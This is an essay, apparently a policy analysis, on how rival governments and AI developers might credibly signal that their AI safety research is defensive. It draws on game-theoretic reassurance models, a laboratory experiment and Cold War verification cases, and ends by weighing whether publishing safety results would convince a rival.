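Smaller gestures are enough when players are more suspicious of each other, because a hostile player that copies a gesture also takes a risk. If its opponent is probably hostile too, it will probably be exploited in round one and have nobody to exploit in round two, so even a small stake deters it from copying the gesture.

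We can check the derivation against Yoder and Haynes, who list the outcome they expect for 18 combinations of trust and stakes. They expect separation at stakes of 0.8 and 1 when trust is one third, at stakes of 1 and 2 when trust is one half, and only at stakes of 2 when trust is two thirds. All of these fall within the derived ranges. They classify one borderline case differently. When trust is one third and stakes are 2, a benign player is exactly indifferent, and they assume it defects.

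Below the range, if trust is at least one half, both types cooperate in round one, and the hostile players then exploit the benign ones in round two, when more is at stake. If trust is lower, hostile players copy the gesture only some of the time. If they always copied it, the gesture would carry no information, benign players would stay too suspicious to cooperate in round two, and hostile players would gain nothing by copying. Above the range, everyone defects in both rounds.

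Players may also defect in both rounds simply because they expect each other to, whatever their level of trust and the stakes. Yoder and Haynes follow Kydd in setting this outcome aside, because players who trust each other enough are unlikely to settle on it when both could do better. That argument is weaker for rivals who start at 10% trust.

### Fear makes the target smaller

In the payoffs above, being exploited is only one point worse than mutual defection. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this loss the second-strike disadvantage, and a state that expects superintelligence to decide its survival would put it much higher. If both types lose 12 points from being exploited, as in the earlier example of a state that regards being left behind as a catastrophe, and trust is 0.3, the same derivation gives a range of about 0.069 to 0.074. With a loss of one point, the range would be 0.6 to 1.5.

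The gesture would then have to be worth about 7% of what is ultimately at stake, and an error of half a percentage point could make it fail. Nobody can measure the strategic value of a postponed training run that precisely. Kydd's theorem still implies that a suitable gesture exists, but two frightened governments would find it only by luck.

The model also assumes that both types of sender have the same opinion of the rival, which may be wrong. An honest government that gives its rival only a 10% chance of being benign will risk no more than 0.25. A deceiver that is 60% confident its rival is benign will copy any gesture smaller than 1.2, so no gesture would let the rival tell the two apart. Their opinions may differ less in practice, since both kinds of government would be studying the same rival with similar intelligence, but an aggressor has some reason to think it is the only aggressor.

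### The offensive realists' objection

Offensive realists are international relations scholars who think great powers can never trust each other enough to stop competing. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, assumed in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that states can't be certain of each other's intentions, have survival as their main goal, and act rationally. He concluded that states will fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much power as they can.

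Offensive realists think that a gesture of the right size is rarely available. When states are insecure, a gesture large enough to be convincing is too dangerous for a benign state to make. When they are secure, hostile states can risk the gesture too, and will use it to make their victims feel safe. Yoder and Haynes call this the Goldilocks problem.

Sebastian Rosato gave a fuller version of the case in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). Only a few officials know a state's real plans, and they can lie about them. Great powers rarely make deep arms cuts, because cuts would leave them vulnerable and could make them look irresolute. They also have too many missions to buy only defensive weapons as a signal. Rosato considered future intentions even harder to judge, since new leaders may take over and existing ones may change their minds.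 In his book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), he argued that great powers can rarely if ever be confident of each other's good intentions. He applied this argument even to cases that others cite as examples of mutual trust, such as Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906.

Kydd solves the Goldilocks problem using the difference between benign and hostile states' payoffs. Both lose the same amount if the other side exploits them, but a hostile state that makes a gesture also gives up the chance to exploit the other side. At any level of trust, a benign state is therefore willing to risk a little more than a hostile one. Kydd concluded that two states that want only security can always find signals that will reassure each other, however mistrustful they are at the start.

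This answers the claim that no suitable gesture can exist, but not everything in Rosato's argument. Rosato notes that a state that wants only security may still plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. In Kydd's model, that state would count as hostile, whatever its motives. A government might sincerely believe that it must build the most powerful AI systems first for AI to be safe. Its safety research would be genuine, but it would still prefer that its rival stop while it carried on. If such a government refused to make a gesture, the rival would be right to take the refusal as a warning, even though nobody had lied about the research.

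The problem of future intentions also remains. Kydd assumes that players keep the same type in both rounds, so whatever round one reveals is still true in round two. Of the three parts of a safety research claim, the promise not to turn the results against the rival later depends most on this assumption.

Types that can change can also encourage cooperation. *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025) models states whose preferences can shift through contact with others. This gives a benign state an extra reason to cooperate first, and even to continue after an unfriendly response, because its example might make the other side more cooperative. Two benign states can still come into conflict in this model, partly through mechanisms that the standard model omits.

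### What happened when people played the game

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory at Purdue University. Their 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, provided 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In each game, the computer paired two players at random and assigned each a type, benign or hostile. Each player knew their own type but only the probability that the other was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The stakes in round one were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times those in round two.

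The players received real money on the same scale as the payoffs above. In round two, a benign player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for exploiting the other, $0.33 for mutual defection and nothing for being exploited. After round one, players guessed each other's type and said how sure they were. They earned $0.50 if they guessed correctly.

In theory, benign players should have cooperated in round one under 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and pairs of benign players should always have cooperated in round two under 14 of them.

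The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd expected. Hostile players' cooperation fell sharply as the stakes rose from 0.2 to 0.4, while benign players' cooperation stayed roughly level up to 0.6 and then declined. Benign players sent under 60% of the cooperative signals at stakes of 0.2 and nearly 85% at stakes of 2. Players' trust rose more after a gesture with higher stakes. Benign pairs cooperated most often in round two when the stakes in round one had been intermediate.

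With all trust levels combined, round-two cooperation among benign pairs peaked at just over 40%, at stakes of 0.6. With high trust, it peaked at 54%, at stakes of 1. With low trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time at intermediate stakes, even though the model predicts that all of them would cooperate at two of the values tested in that range.

Much of the failure came from benign players, who defected in round one 43.4% of the time when cooperating would have paid. With high trust and stakes of 0.6, cooperating in round one had an expected payoff of $0.91, compared with $0.65 for defecting, even given how other participants actually behaved. When cooperating was the rational choice, benign players who defected also misread the evidence more often than those who cooperated. After the other player cooperated, the defectors' trust rose by 0.189 on average, compared with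 0.254 for the cooperators. The defectors guessed the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Players also did not learn from experience, since behaviour hardly changed over a session.

If the three levels of trust came up equally often, about half of all players were benign. A benign player was then between five and six times as likely as a hostile one to cooperate at stakes of 2, but less than one and a half times as likely at stakes of 0.2. By this rough calculation, a rival who started out 30% confident that the other side was benign would become about 71% confident after the larger gesture, but would stay below 40% after the smaller one. Even the larger gesture would leave the rival well short of the 92% confidence that the frightened state in the earlier example needed before it would hold back.

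### What each side can take from the experiment

The results support Kydd's account. Costlier gestures were more reliable signals, receivers treated them that way, and moderately costly ones led to the most cooperation. This pattern held at every level of trust, though less clearly at some than at others. Offensive realists who say that gestures carry no information have to explain why hostile players avoided the costly ones.

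The results partly support the offensive realists, since many players assumed the worst without good reason and low initial trust made reassurance much harder. Kydd proves only that some suitable gesture exists, and in his model the range of such gestures narrows as trust falls, so Yoder and Haynes don't treat the poor results under low trust as a refutation of his logic. But they reject his more optimistic conclusion that mistrust doesn't affect whether reassurance is feasible.

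They also think offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states, because a rational state would learn from a costly signal, though the theory may still describe how some people behave. On this view, worst-case thinking comes from particular leaders and political cultures rather than from the international system, so the same gesture could succeed with one government and fail with its successor.

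Students may not represent officials well, since foreign ministries have more experience and might come closer to the rational prediction. But trust was also unusually easy to build in the laboratory, because everyone knew the payoffs and the odds, and nobody could hide a move. A government judging a rival's AI programme would have none of these advantages, so the laboratory results are more likely to overstate how well reassurance works than to understate it.

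In preliminary trials at a trust level of one third, Yoder and Haynes found that reassurance worked best at lower stakes than the model implied. People were more afraid of a large first gesture than they should have been. Two suspicious states would probably do better to start near the bottom of the range, even if a few more deceivers went undetected.

### A sequence of AI gestures

If the first gesture has to be small and the rival is still suspicious afterwards, more gestures will have to follow. Kydd (2000), in *Overcoming Mistrust*, formalised the common intuition that trust grows from small cooperative beginnings and extended it to groups of more than two players. The extension matters for AI because several states and companies would have to believe one another.

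Adding a middle round to the two-round game allows a larger first gesture. Suppose trust is 0.1, so that a single gesture has to fall between 0.2 and 0.25. If a round with stakes of 0.5 is added between the gesture and the final round, a benign player can gain 3 points from a benign partner after the first gesture, instead of 2. A hostile player can gain only 2.5, because it must cooperate in the middle round to keep passing as benign. The range for the first gesture rises to 0.25 to 0.375 and becomes wider, because each extra round of honest cooperation is worth more to a benign player than to a hostile one. A sequence of 0.3, 0.5 and 1 would then work, although a first gesture of 0.3 would have been too risky without the middle round.

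For two rival AI programmes, the steps might look like this. The stakes are invented, and both sides would act at the same time.

| Stakes | Gesture | What a deceiver passes up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Each side suspends one important capability project for three months. | A short lead in one area while the rival stands still |
| 0.5 | Each side postpones its next large training run for six months. | A more general lead, which would be harder for the rival to close |
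| 1 | Each side accepts lasting limits on capability research. | A chance to pull decisively ahead |

The size of a first gesture depends on what a deceiver would give up by making it, not its financial cost, and must be judged against the stakes of the final round. If that round would decide which state dominates the century, delaying one project by three months may be far too small a sacrifice to deter a deceiver from making the gesture.

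The sequence would expose greedier deceivers earlier. Yoder notes that in models of reassurance, the greediest states consistently prefer to pursue their aims at once rather than wait, even if this provokes damaging opposition. A small first gesture can expose such a state. A more patient deceiver would make the same gesture with little reluctance, so exposing it would take a larger gesture. A rival should therefore still require the second step after the first succeeds.

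The sequence depends on each side being able to see whether the other has cooperated. Suppose a rival starts 30% confident that the other side is sincere and would catch a secretly continued project half the time, and that every deceiver would continue one. Finding nothing would raise the rival's confidence only to 46%, and even a benign player with mild fears needs 50% for the final round. A larger gesture would not solve this, because a deceiver that cheated in secret would give up nothing and would gain more while the other side held back. If the rival could catch cheating 90% of the time, finding nothing would raise its confidence to 81%. Two governments planning such a sequence might therefore do better to choose a first project whose suspension is easy to confirm than one whose value is exactly right.

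Mistakes become more dangerous as the sequence gets longer. Kydd used a model of a game played once to argue that tragic conflicts between states that want only security should be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that when the game is repeated, tragic conflict can remain quite likely even as the chance of misreading any single move approaches zero.

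The worst case is a private mistake, in which one side wrongly concludes that the other has restarted a suspended project and quietly restarts its own. The other side sees this as an unprovoked betrayal and responds in kind. Cooperation can eventually recover when both sides know what each has observed, so it would help if the two governments exchanged their findings after each step, before either reacted.

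## Has any state shown that its dual-use research was defensive?

In the best-documented cases, no state has shown that a whole research programme was defensive. Some have convinced rivals of narrower facts, such as the power of an explosion or what happened to a stock of uranium. Biology is the closest parallel to AI, because anyone defending against a germ has to learn most of what an attacker would need. Enemark explains in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that defenders and attackers both have to study how a germ infects people, evades the immune system, resists drugs and survives dispersal.

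The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It doesn't mention research, and it allows germs and toxins in types and quantities that suit protective or other peaceful purposes. It also has no provisions for verification, because the Soviet Union would not have considered on-site inspections at the time.

### Biopreparat

In 1973 the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that did research for a secret weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how the programme used genetic engineering to try to make germs more useful as weapons than natural ones. President Nixon had publicly ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, but this did not dissuade Soviet leaders from expanding theirs.

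An outbreak of anthrax near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 made Western governments suspicious. But American and British leaders raised the issue only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Soviet biological weapons institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal Soviet papers from the months that followed. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the United States. The defence minister objected that this would contradict all earlier Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons, and the ministry backed down the next day. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, assured his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no such weapons. When a state has lied for years, telling the truth exposes the earlier lies, so even reformers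 have a reason to keep quiet.

The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, nevertheless let a joint British and American team into four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who took part, described the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). At Obolensk, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing airborne germs. At Koltsova, technicians admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, staff said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and some sealed milling machines were for grinding salt.

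A deceptive host might have risked very little by allowing the visits. Long negotiations over access, vaccinations and team size gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. The visitors saw through the stories because they knew from Pasechnik what to look for, and they went home more suspicious than before. Their reports remain classified, so outsiders depend on participants' accounts. But a former deputy director of Biopreparat, who was on the Soviet side during the visits, later defected as well and confirmed the deception.

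In December 1991, a Soviet team visited four American sites. It saw dilapidated storage bunkers, old fermenters and derelict weapon-filling lines, all left over from before 1969, and declared that the United States had mothballed its capability. David Kelly thought this was an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. Even so, the remains of an abandoned programme can look like a reserve capability to anyone who wants to find one.

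### Why the trilateral process broke down

In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to each other's non-military sites at any time, subject to protection for trade secrets. They left the rules for military sites to later talks. According to a British minister's answer in Parliament, Western officials visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of them they found evidence of activity since 1975, such as hardened buildings for large-scale production and space for weapon-filling lines.

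Disputes over the definition of a site limited what the visitors could see. Two of the sites shared their grounds with other suspect organisations. The Russian hosts defined a site by its legal boundaries and would open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up another of their four visits.

The return visits caused trouble with industry. When the Russians asked to see two American plants belonging to Pfizer, the company was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene. David Kelly thought that the industry's anger contributed to America's decision in July 2001 to reject a draft system for verifying compliance with the convention. A visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool went better. The Russians suspected the firm of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. With government advisers at hand, the firm gave enough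 access to show, in Kelly's judgement, that it had never done prohibited work. This was the nearest the process came to clearing a dual-use site, though Kelly was a British official judging a British firm.

The process collapsed mainly because Russia never opened its military laboratories or fully accounted for its past work. In 1994 the British and Americans described their own former programmes in confidence and got a disappointing presentation in return. Western leaders also had other business with Russia that was more likely to succeed. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state, who did not reply. Zilinskas reports that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior Russian officials again said that the Soviet programme had been strictly defensive.

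David Kelly concluded that no investigative procedure yet devised could determine whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good. Dando and Whitby (2025) still expect that an effective convention will need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons, but they think rapid progress is unlikely.

### Three American projects

In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects that the government considered defensive. Enemark points out that the reporters' work seems to be the only public source on them.

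| Project | What it did | Case for calling it defensive | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision, 1997–2000 | Built and tested a small bomb of Soviet design, filled with stand-ins for dangerous germs | Defenders needed to know how an enemy's weapon would behave | The convention bans delivery devices designed for hostile use, whatever the builder intends |
| Bacchus, 1999–2000 | Built a working plant from commercially available equipment and made two pounds of harmless stand-ins for anthrax | It tested whether terrorists could do the same without anyone noticing | The plant lacked only a dangerous germ |
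| Jefferson, early 2001 | Worked on reproducing a vaccine-resistant anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in 1997 | The plan was to make a gram or less, to prepare for a known threat | A germ that defeats a vaccine may have no peaceful use in any quantity |

Enemark finds Clear Vision the hardest to defend. The convention allows germs to be held for peaceful purposes, but it makes no such exception for weapons designed to deliver them. James Leonard, who led the American negotiators, explained that such an exception would have let any country build all the components of a weapon in the name of defence.

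Other governments had almost no way to test the American explanation. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, cites diplomats who said that the United States had left the work out of its annual declarations under the convention. A state with offensive aims would also say that its work was defensive, so the statement alone was weak evidence. The one-gram limit was more informative, since it would stop such a state from building up a stock, but it would not stop the state from learning how to make the strain, which is what matters most in research.

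In 2004 an official at a planned American biodefence centre listed its tasks as acquiring, growing, modifying, storing, stabilising, packaging and dispersing germs. Enemark observes that an offensive programme would use the same words. A year later the State Department accused China of maintaining parts of an offensive programme, citing published Chinese studies of how germs survive in the air. American officials were thus unwilling to give Chinese scientists the benefit of the doubt they expected for their own. Enemark doesn't measure how much the American projects changed other governments' beliefs, but argues that such work weakens the norm against biological weapons and could prompt other countries to start "defensive" programmes too.

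### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The more encouraging cases from the Cold War mostly concern large objects. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required missile early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country and face outwards, so that neither superpower could use them to run a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet Union built a radar deep in Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk, facing across its own territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking satellites, but the Reagan administration said it would guide anti-missile weapons.

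Both explanations were wrong. In *The Glasnost tours*, Hoffman (2010) published a CIA report from June 1986 which concluded that the radar filled a gap in early warning and that its builders had chosen the site to save money and be near transport. That December, a Soviet official acknowledged in an internal memo that the radar broke the treaty. The Soviet government was therefore lying about a radar whose real purpose was fairly defensive.

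In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of the US Congress, their staff and two scientists visit the radar site. They spent four hours there and took about a thousand photographs. They thought the building shoddy, found no protection against a nuclear blast, and declared that the radar did not violate the ABM treaty "at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). The State Department did not change its position. The Senate repeated its demand for dismantlement on 16 September, days after the visit, according to a compliance report in the Reagan Library (1987). The visitors had good evidence that the radar could not run a missile defence, but the treaty also restricted where it could be built and which way it could face.

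A deceptive state would have given up little by showing visitors an empty building at least two years from completion. The tour was also useful to the Soviet side. Shevardnadze cited it when he asked to send experts to an American radar in Greenland, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* pointed out that the tour suited Soviet hopes of preserving the ABM Treaty as a limit on American missile defence. A year later, American officials were still arguing over whether to declare a material breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

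Giving up the radar was a larger sacrifice. Gorbachev announced a pause in construction in October 1987, and Moscow later agreed to dismantle the disputed parts. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament in October 1989 that the radar had been an open violation. He said the leadership had taken four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed a memo two years earlier recommending that they hold out for American concessions. The United States had also made dismantlement a condition of a treaty on strategic weapons, so Moscow had a practical reason to comply, in addition to any wish to be honest.

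Refusing a visit can also be misleading, because a state may keep a laboratory closed when it is behind, and the rival will probably assume it is ahead. In February 1987 Soviet party officials turned down a proposal to show Americans the Sary Shagan test site, where the Pentagon said the Soviet Union had lasers capable of attacking satellites. The officials' staff had warned that visitors would see how old the equipment was. American scientists who visited in July 1989 found lasers comparable to industrial ones sold in the West.

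### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and wanted better ways to measure Soviet explosions. An American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, took a first step in July 1986 by setting up seismic monitors at the Soviet test site of Semipalatinsk. To satisfy the Soviet military, it agreed that the monitors would be switched off if testing resumed. They were still somewhat useful, because switching them off would have alerted Washington that a test was coming.

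In 1988 the two governments went further with the Joint Verification Experiment. Scientists from both sides measured one explosion in Nevada on 17 August and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The aim, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), was to agree on how to verify the 1974 treaty. The Americans favoured CORRTEX, a method in which engineers bury a cable near the bomb and calculate its power from how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. After the second test, the White House called the method effective and unintrusive in another statement held by the library. It was judging the method it preferred, but both governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

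A deceiver could easily behave well for one announced test. Routine measurement would constrain it more, because it could no longer exceed the limit unnoticed. The experiment let both governments try out an instrument before they had to rely on it, which made the later agreement easier to reach. Relations were already improving, so the experiment may have hastened an agreement that would have come without it. Neither side learned from it what the other wanted its warheads for.

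### Gorbachev's unequal cuts

Gorbachev's arms cuts gave more direct evidence of Soviet aims. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A year after the treaty, Gorbachev told the United Nations that Soviet forces would shrink by 500,000 troops, whatever the West did. He also promised to withdraw 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units equipped for river crossings. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have been especially reluctant to lose these forces.

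American doubts about Soviet intentions faded in stages. In Moscow in May 1988, Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another era. His successor, George H. W. Bush, was warier and opened his presidency with a long review of policy toward the Soviet Union. The doubts faded further when Soviet troops stayed in their barracks while communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in late 1989. Kydd's model treats such concessions as reassurance. The main rival explanation is that a failing economy could no longer support the army. If so, the Soviet Union gave up less than the size of the cuts suggests, and the cuts, though they did remove tanks, are weaker evidence of its motives.

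In the same years, Gorbachev's government was hiding Biopreparat. Moscow was honest about missiles, but a rival who inferred from the missile cuts that it was also honest about biological weapons would have been wrong. Models that give each state a single type can't represent a state that is honest about one program and deceptive about another. Hoffman's papers also show that officials misled one another and Gorbachev, so a leader may make a sincere promise without knowing what the laboratories are doing.

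### South Africa's uranium

South Africa gave the most thorough proof. In 1971 its government approved secret research on nuclear explosives, after a committee had studied their use in mining, and in 1974 the prime minister redirected the work towards weapons. The country built six bombs and part of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in February 1990. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but de Klerk did not disclose the bombs until March 1993. By then officials had destroyed most of the classified documents.

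The inspectors could still weigh the uranium. About 0.71% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which an enrichment plant separates but does not create or destroy. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing about 710 kg of uranium-235. If its waste and low-enriched product contain 600 kg of uranium-235, its highly enriched product should contain about 110 kg, less any losses. If the state declared only 60 kg, it would have to explain the other 50 kg.

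The amount of enriched uranium South Africa declared did not at first match estimates of what its plant could have made. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), inspectors examined many thousands of operating records, and the operators supplied reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant. The discrepancy shrank until the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made. The inspectors also visited every facility they asked to see, including some that South Africa had not listed. According to South African History Online, the agency confirmed the dismantlement in August 1994. To hide enough material for a bomb, South Africa would have had to forge years of records that agreed with one another and with the remaining uranium.

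Politics also helped South Africa. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), Robert Kelley, who was an inspector in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, writes that South Africa, which was going through radical internal change, was trusted enough to keep large amounts of highly enriched uranium under inspection. By contrast, Libya gave up a failing programme after the invasion of Iraq, and the Americans removed even a storage cylinder of uranium compound. South Africa's proof was still incomplete, because no international body verified the end of its chemical and biological weapons programmes.

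### Iraq disarms and is not believed

Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons of mass destruction in the summer of 1991 and disbanded the programmes soon afterwards, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*. Destroying the weapons without witnesses also destroyed the regime's best evidence that it had disarmed. A state that still had its weapons could have made the same claim just as easily. Robert Kelley's first lesson from the three countries is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it.

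Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains why Iraq did not disclose everything. Further revelations made other states unlikely to lift their sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. Saddam Hussein also had trouble controlling his subordinates, who behaved as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

Iraq's honest efforts to cooperate could look like evidence of guilt. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, cited an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove references to nerve agents. Powell took this as proof of obstruction, but a later Pentagon study, described in Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, found that he had misread it.

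By 2003 Iraq was cooperating extensively, and Robert Kelley writes that the IAEA thoroughly documented the absence of any nuclear programme, but this changed few minds in Washington. In a later review, quoted by PJ Media (2012), the CIA found that Iraq's statements had been mostly accurate since the end of 1995, and that its own analysts had spent too little time considering whether Iraq had changed. David Kelly, who led several inspections in Iraq, had written in 2002 that it was "remotely possible" that Russia and Iraq had both ended their programmes, which turned out to be largely true of Iraq.

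Disbelief may not fully explain the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, writes that some scholars think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, while others think it wanted to preserve American dominance. If the second group is right, better evidence of disarmament might not have prevented the invasion. Scholars writing on the Duck of Minerva blog argue that Washington feared a large and rapid shift of power if Iraq got nuclear weapons. If so, even modest remaining doubt could have been enough to lead to an invasion, as with the frightened state in the earlier example that needed 92% confidence.

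### What the successes have in common

Receivers changed their minds most when the sender gave up something important and they could measure the loss for themselves. Visits alone achieved less. They left the dispute over Krasnoyarsk unchanged and worsened the one over Biopreparat. An account of the past that inspectors could compare with other evidence also helped. South Africa gave a fairly complete account, though late, while Russia never gave one that inspectors could check in this way.

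Political change usually came before the signals. Gorbachev and de Klerk had already decided to take their countries in a new direction, and their rivals could see this in much more than weapons policy, so it is hard to say how much of the trust came from the signals. Iraq made a real sacrifice without a change of regime and got almost no credit for it.

Even the successes support only parts of the claim an AI programme would make. South Africa offered good evidence that it had no hidden stock of bomb material, and Gorbachev's cuts were evidence about what the Soviet Union might do later. Neither case required anyone to judge from the work itself whether a laboratory's research was defensive. The trilateral process, which failed, did require that judgement.

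### Where the parallel with AI fails

Software leaves fewer physical traces than any of these weapons. Inspectors in South Africa could look for missing uranium because removing it leaves a shortfall. A developer can copy an AI model and still have the original, so copying leaves no shortfall to find. Inspectors could count data centres, as they count missiles, but the research inside them is closer to biology. If anything, it is harder to inspect, because a biology lab may have visible equipment, such as an aerosol chamber, that inspectors can ask it to explain.

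Most of the leading AI research also takes place in companies. Gorbachev could order a secret installation to admit visitors, whereas the American government needed its vice-president to get Russian visitors into two drug factories. An AI company would have similar worries about its secrets, and its visitors might come from a country with competing firms.

AI research also moves faster than any of the verification efforts did. Western visitors first entered Biopreparat more than a year after Pasechnik defected, and the IAEA took almost three years to check South Africa's account. The jump in the share of Anthropic's research led by its own model took six months, so an inspection as long as South Africa's would describe a programme that no longer existed.

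The best evidence against Biopreparat came from people who had worked there. The visitors knew where to look and which explanations to doubt because of information from Pasechnik, a former employee. If AI agents do more of the work in a hidden programme, fewer people will know enough to expose it.

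## Would publishing safety results convince a rival?

Publishing is the least intrusive way to back up a safety research claim, because the sender lets nobody into its laboratories and chooses what to release. A published paper shows that somebody did the safety work it describes, but it is not evidence about the sender's unpublished work. A deceiver can run a real safety team alongside a hidden capability team and publish only the safety team's papers.

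Suppose two laboratories each run 100 projects, with 90 on safety at one and 30 at the other. If each publishes its best 20 safety papers, a rival cannot tell from the papers which laboratory devotes more of its research to safety. A rival cannot tell this from a large total either. In an update on its responsible AI work, Google (2025) counted more than 300 research papers on responsibility and safety. A rival would want to know what share of Google's research these made up, and how many of them presented capability gains as safety progress.

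Publishing also helps a project recruit researchers, measure its work against outside standards, and gain prestige, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. A deceiver gets these benefits too. If 95% of honest senders and 85% of deceivers would publish safety papers, a rival who starts out 30% confident that the sender is honest becomes only 32% confident after seeing some. If the sender publishes nothing, the rival's confidence falls to 12.5%. Staying silent therefore lowers a sender's credibility more than publishing ordinary papers raises it.

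### The most convincing results are the hardest to give away

Publishing a safety result is a costly signal when the rival can use the result to catch up. A deceptive sender that plans to exploit its lead loses more by giving part of it away than an honest sender does.

In the earlier example, being believed was worth 30 to an honest sender and 50 to a deceiver. Suppose each month of lead is worth 2 to the honest sender and 8 to the deceiver. Both will publish a result that saves the rival one month of work, because they lose only 2 and 8. The deceiver won't publish a result that saves the rival more than 6.25 months, but the honest sender will publish anything that saves less than 15. A result that saves the rival between 6.25 and 15 months is therefore convincing, because only an honest sender will publish it.

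That range narrows if the honest sender fears what its rival would do after catching up. It might then value a month of lead at 4 and publish only results worth less than 7.5 months. At 5 a month, its limit is 6 months, and it would withhold every result that could have convinced the rival. Refusing to publish important results is therefore weak evidence of deception, because an honest sender that feared its rival enough would also refuse.

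A deceiver gives up less if it delays publishing a result. Suppose the rival would have made the same discovery on its own in nine months. The deceiver would lose 72 by publishing at once, which is more than it could gain. If it waited six months, publishing would save the rival only three months and the deceiver would lose only 24, so it would publish. The rival would see the same paper either way, and might not know how long the sender had held it back or whether the sender had already replaced the method with a better one.

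### An evaluation, a tool and a training method

A sender usually gives up little by publishing a safety evaluation. A test of whether a model can help someone design a pathogen lets a rival find that danger in its own models, which is good for the sender too. The part most useful for capability research is elicitation, the techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. They add that a numerical test for a dangerous capability also helps anyone trying to build that capability measure their progress. A cautious sender would hold back its best elicitation techniques and its most sensitive tests. A deceptive sender could publish the rest while giving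 up almost nothing, since it needs tests for its own powerful models anyway.

An interpretability tool is easier for the rival to check. If the sender releases code that flags signs of deception inside a model, the rival can run it on its own models to see whether it works. How much the tool would help capability research is harder to predict. Suppose it has a one in ten chance of saving the rival ten months and otherwise saves none. On average it saves the rival one month, and the deceiver loses only 8 by releasing it. A deceiver that has already used the tool in secret may also know whether it speeds up capability work, and can choose to publish it only if it doesn't.

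The most valuable result to share would be a training method that improves both safety and performance, as training on human feedback did. Sheehan (2026) suggests in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. That seems right as policy, but a deceiver would lose little by sharing such a technique and would be far more reluctant to share one that made a model 2% safer and 25% more capable.

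Publishing that second technique would be good evidence that the sender did not mean to exploit its lead, but it would also be evidence that its "safety" programme was producing large capability gains. A suspicious rival could cite the paper against the sender, as the State Department did with China's published germ studies.

### How hard each form of publication is to fake

A sender can also make a publication more convincing by releasing more of the evidence behind it.

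| What the sender publishes | What the rival gains | How a deceiver could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A summary | The sender's own account of its findings | Write one without doing the work |
| A paper | Methods and results that experts can criticise | Publish real but harmless work, or invent results and hope nobody repeats the experiment |
| Code and data | The means to repeat the experiment | Do real work, but choose which work to show |
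| Negative results | A less flattering record, with fewer gaps | Report trivial failures, or report that a method failed when it worked |
| Plans registered in advance | A dated list of promised studies, so that missing results stand out | Run the experiment before registering it, and leave secret work off the list |
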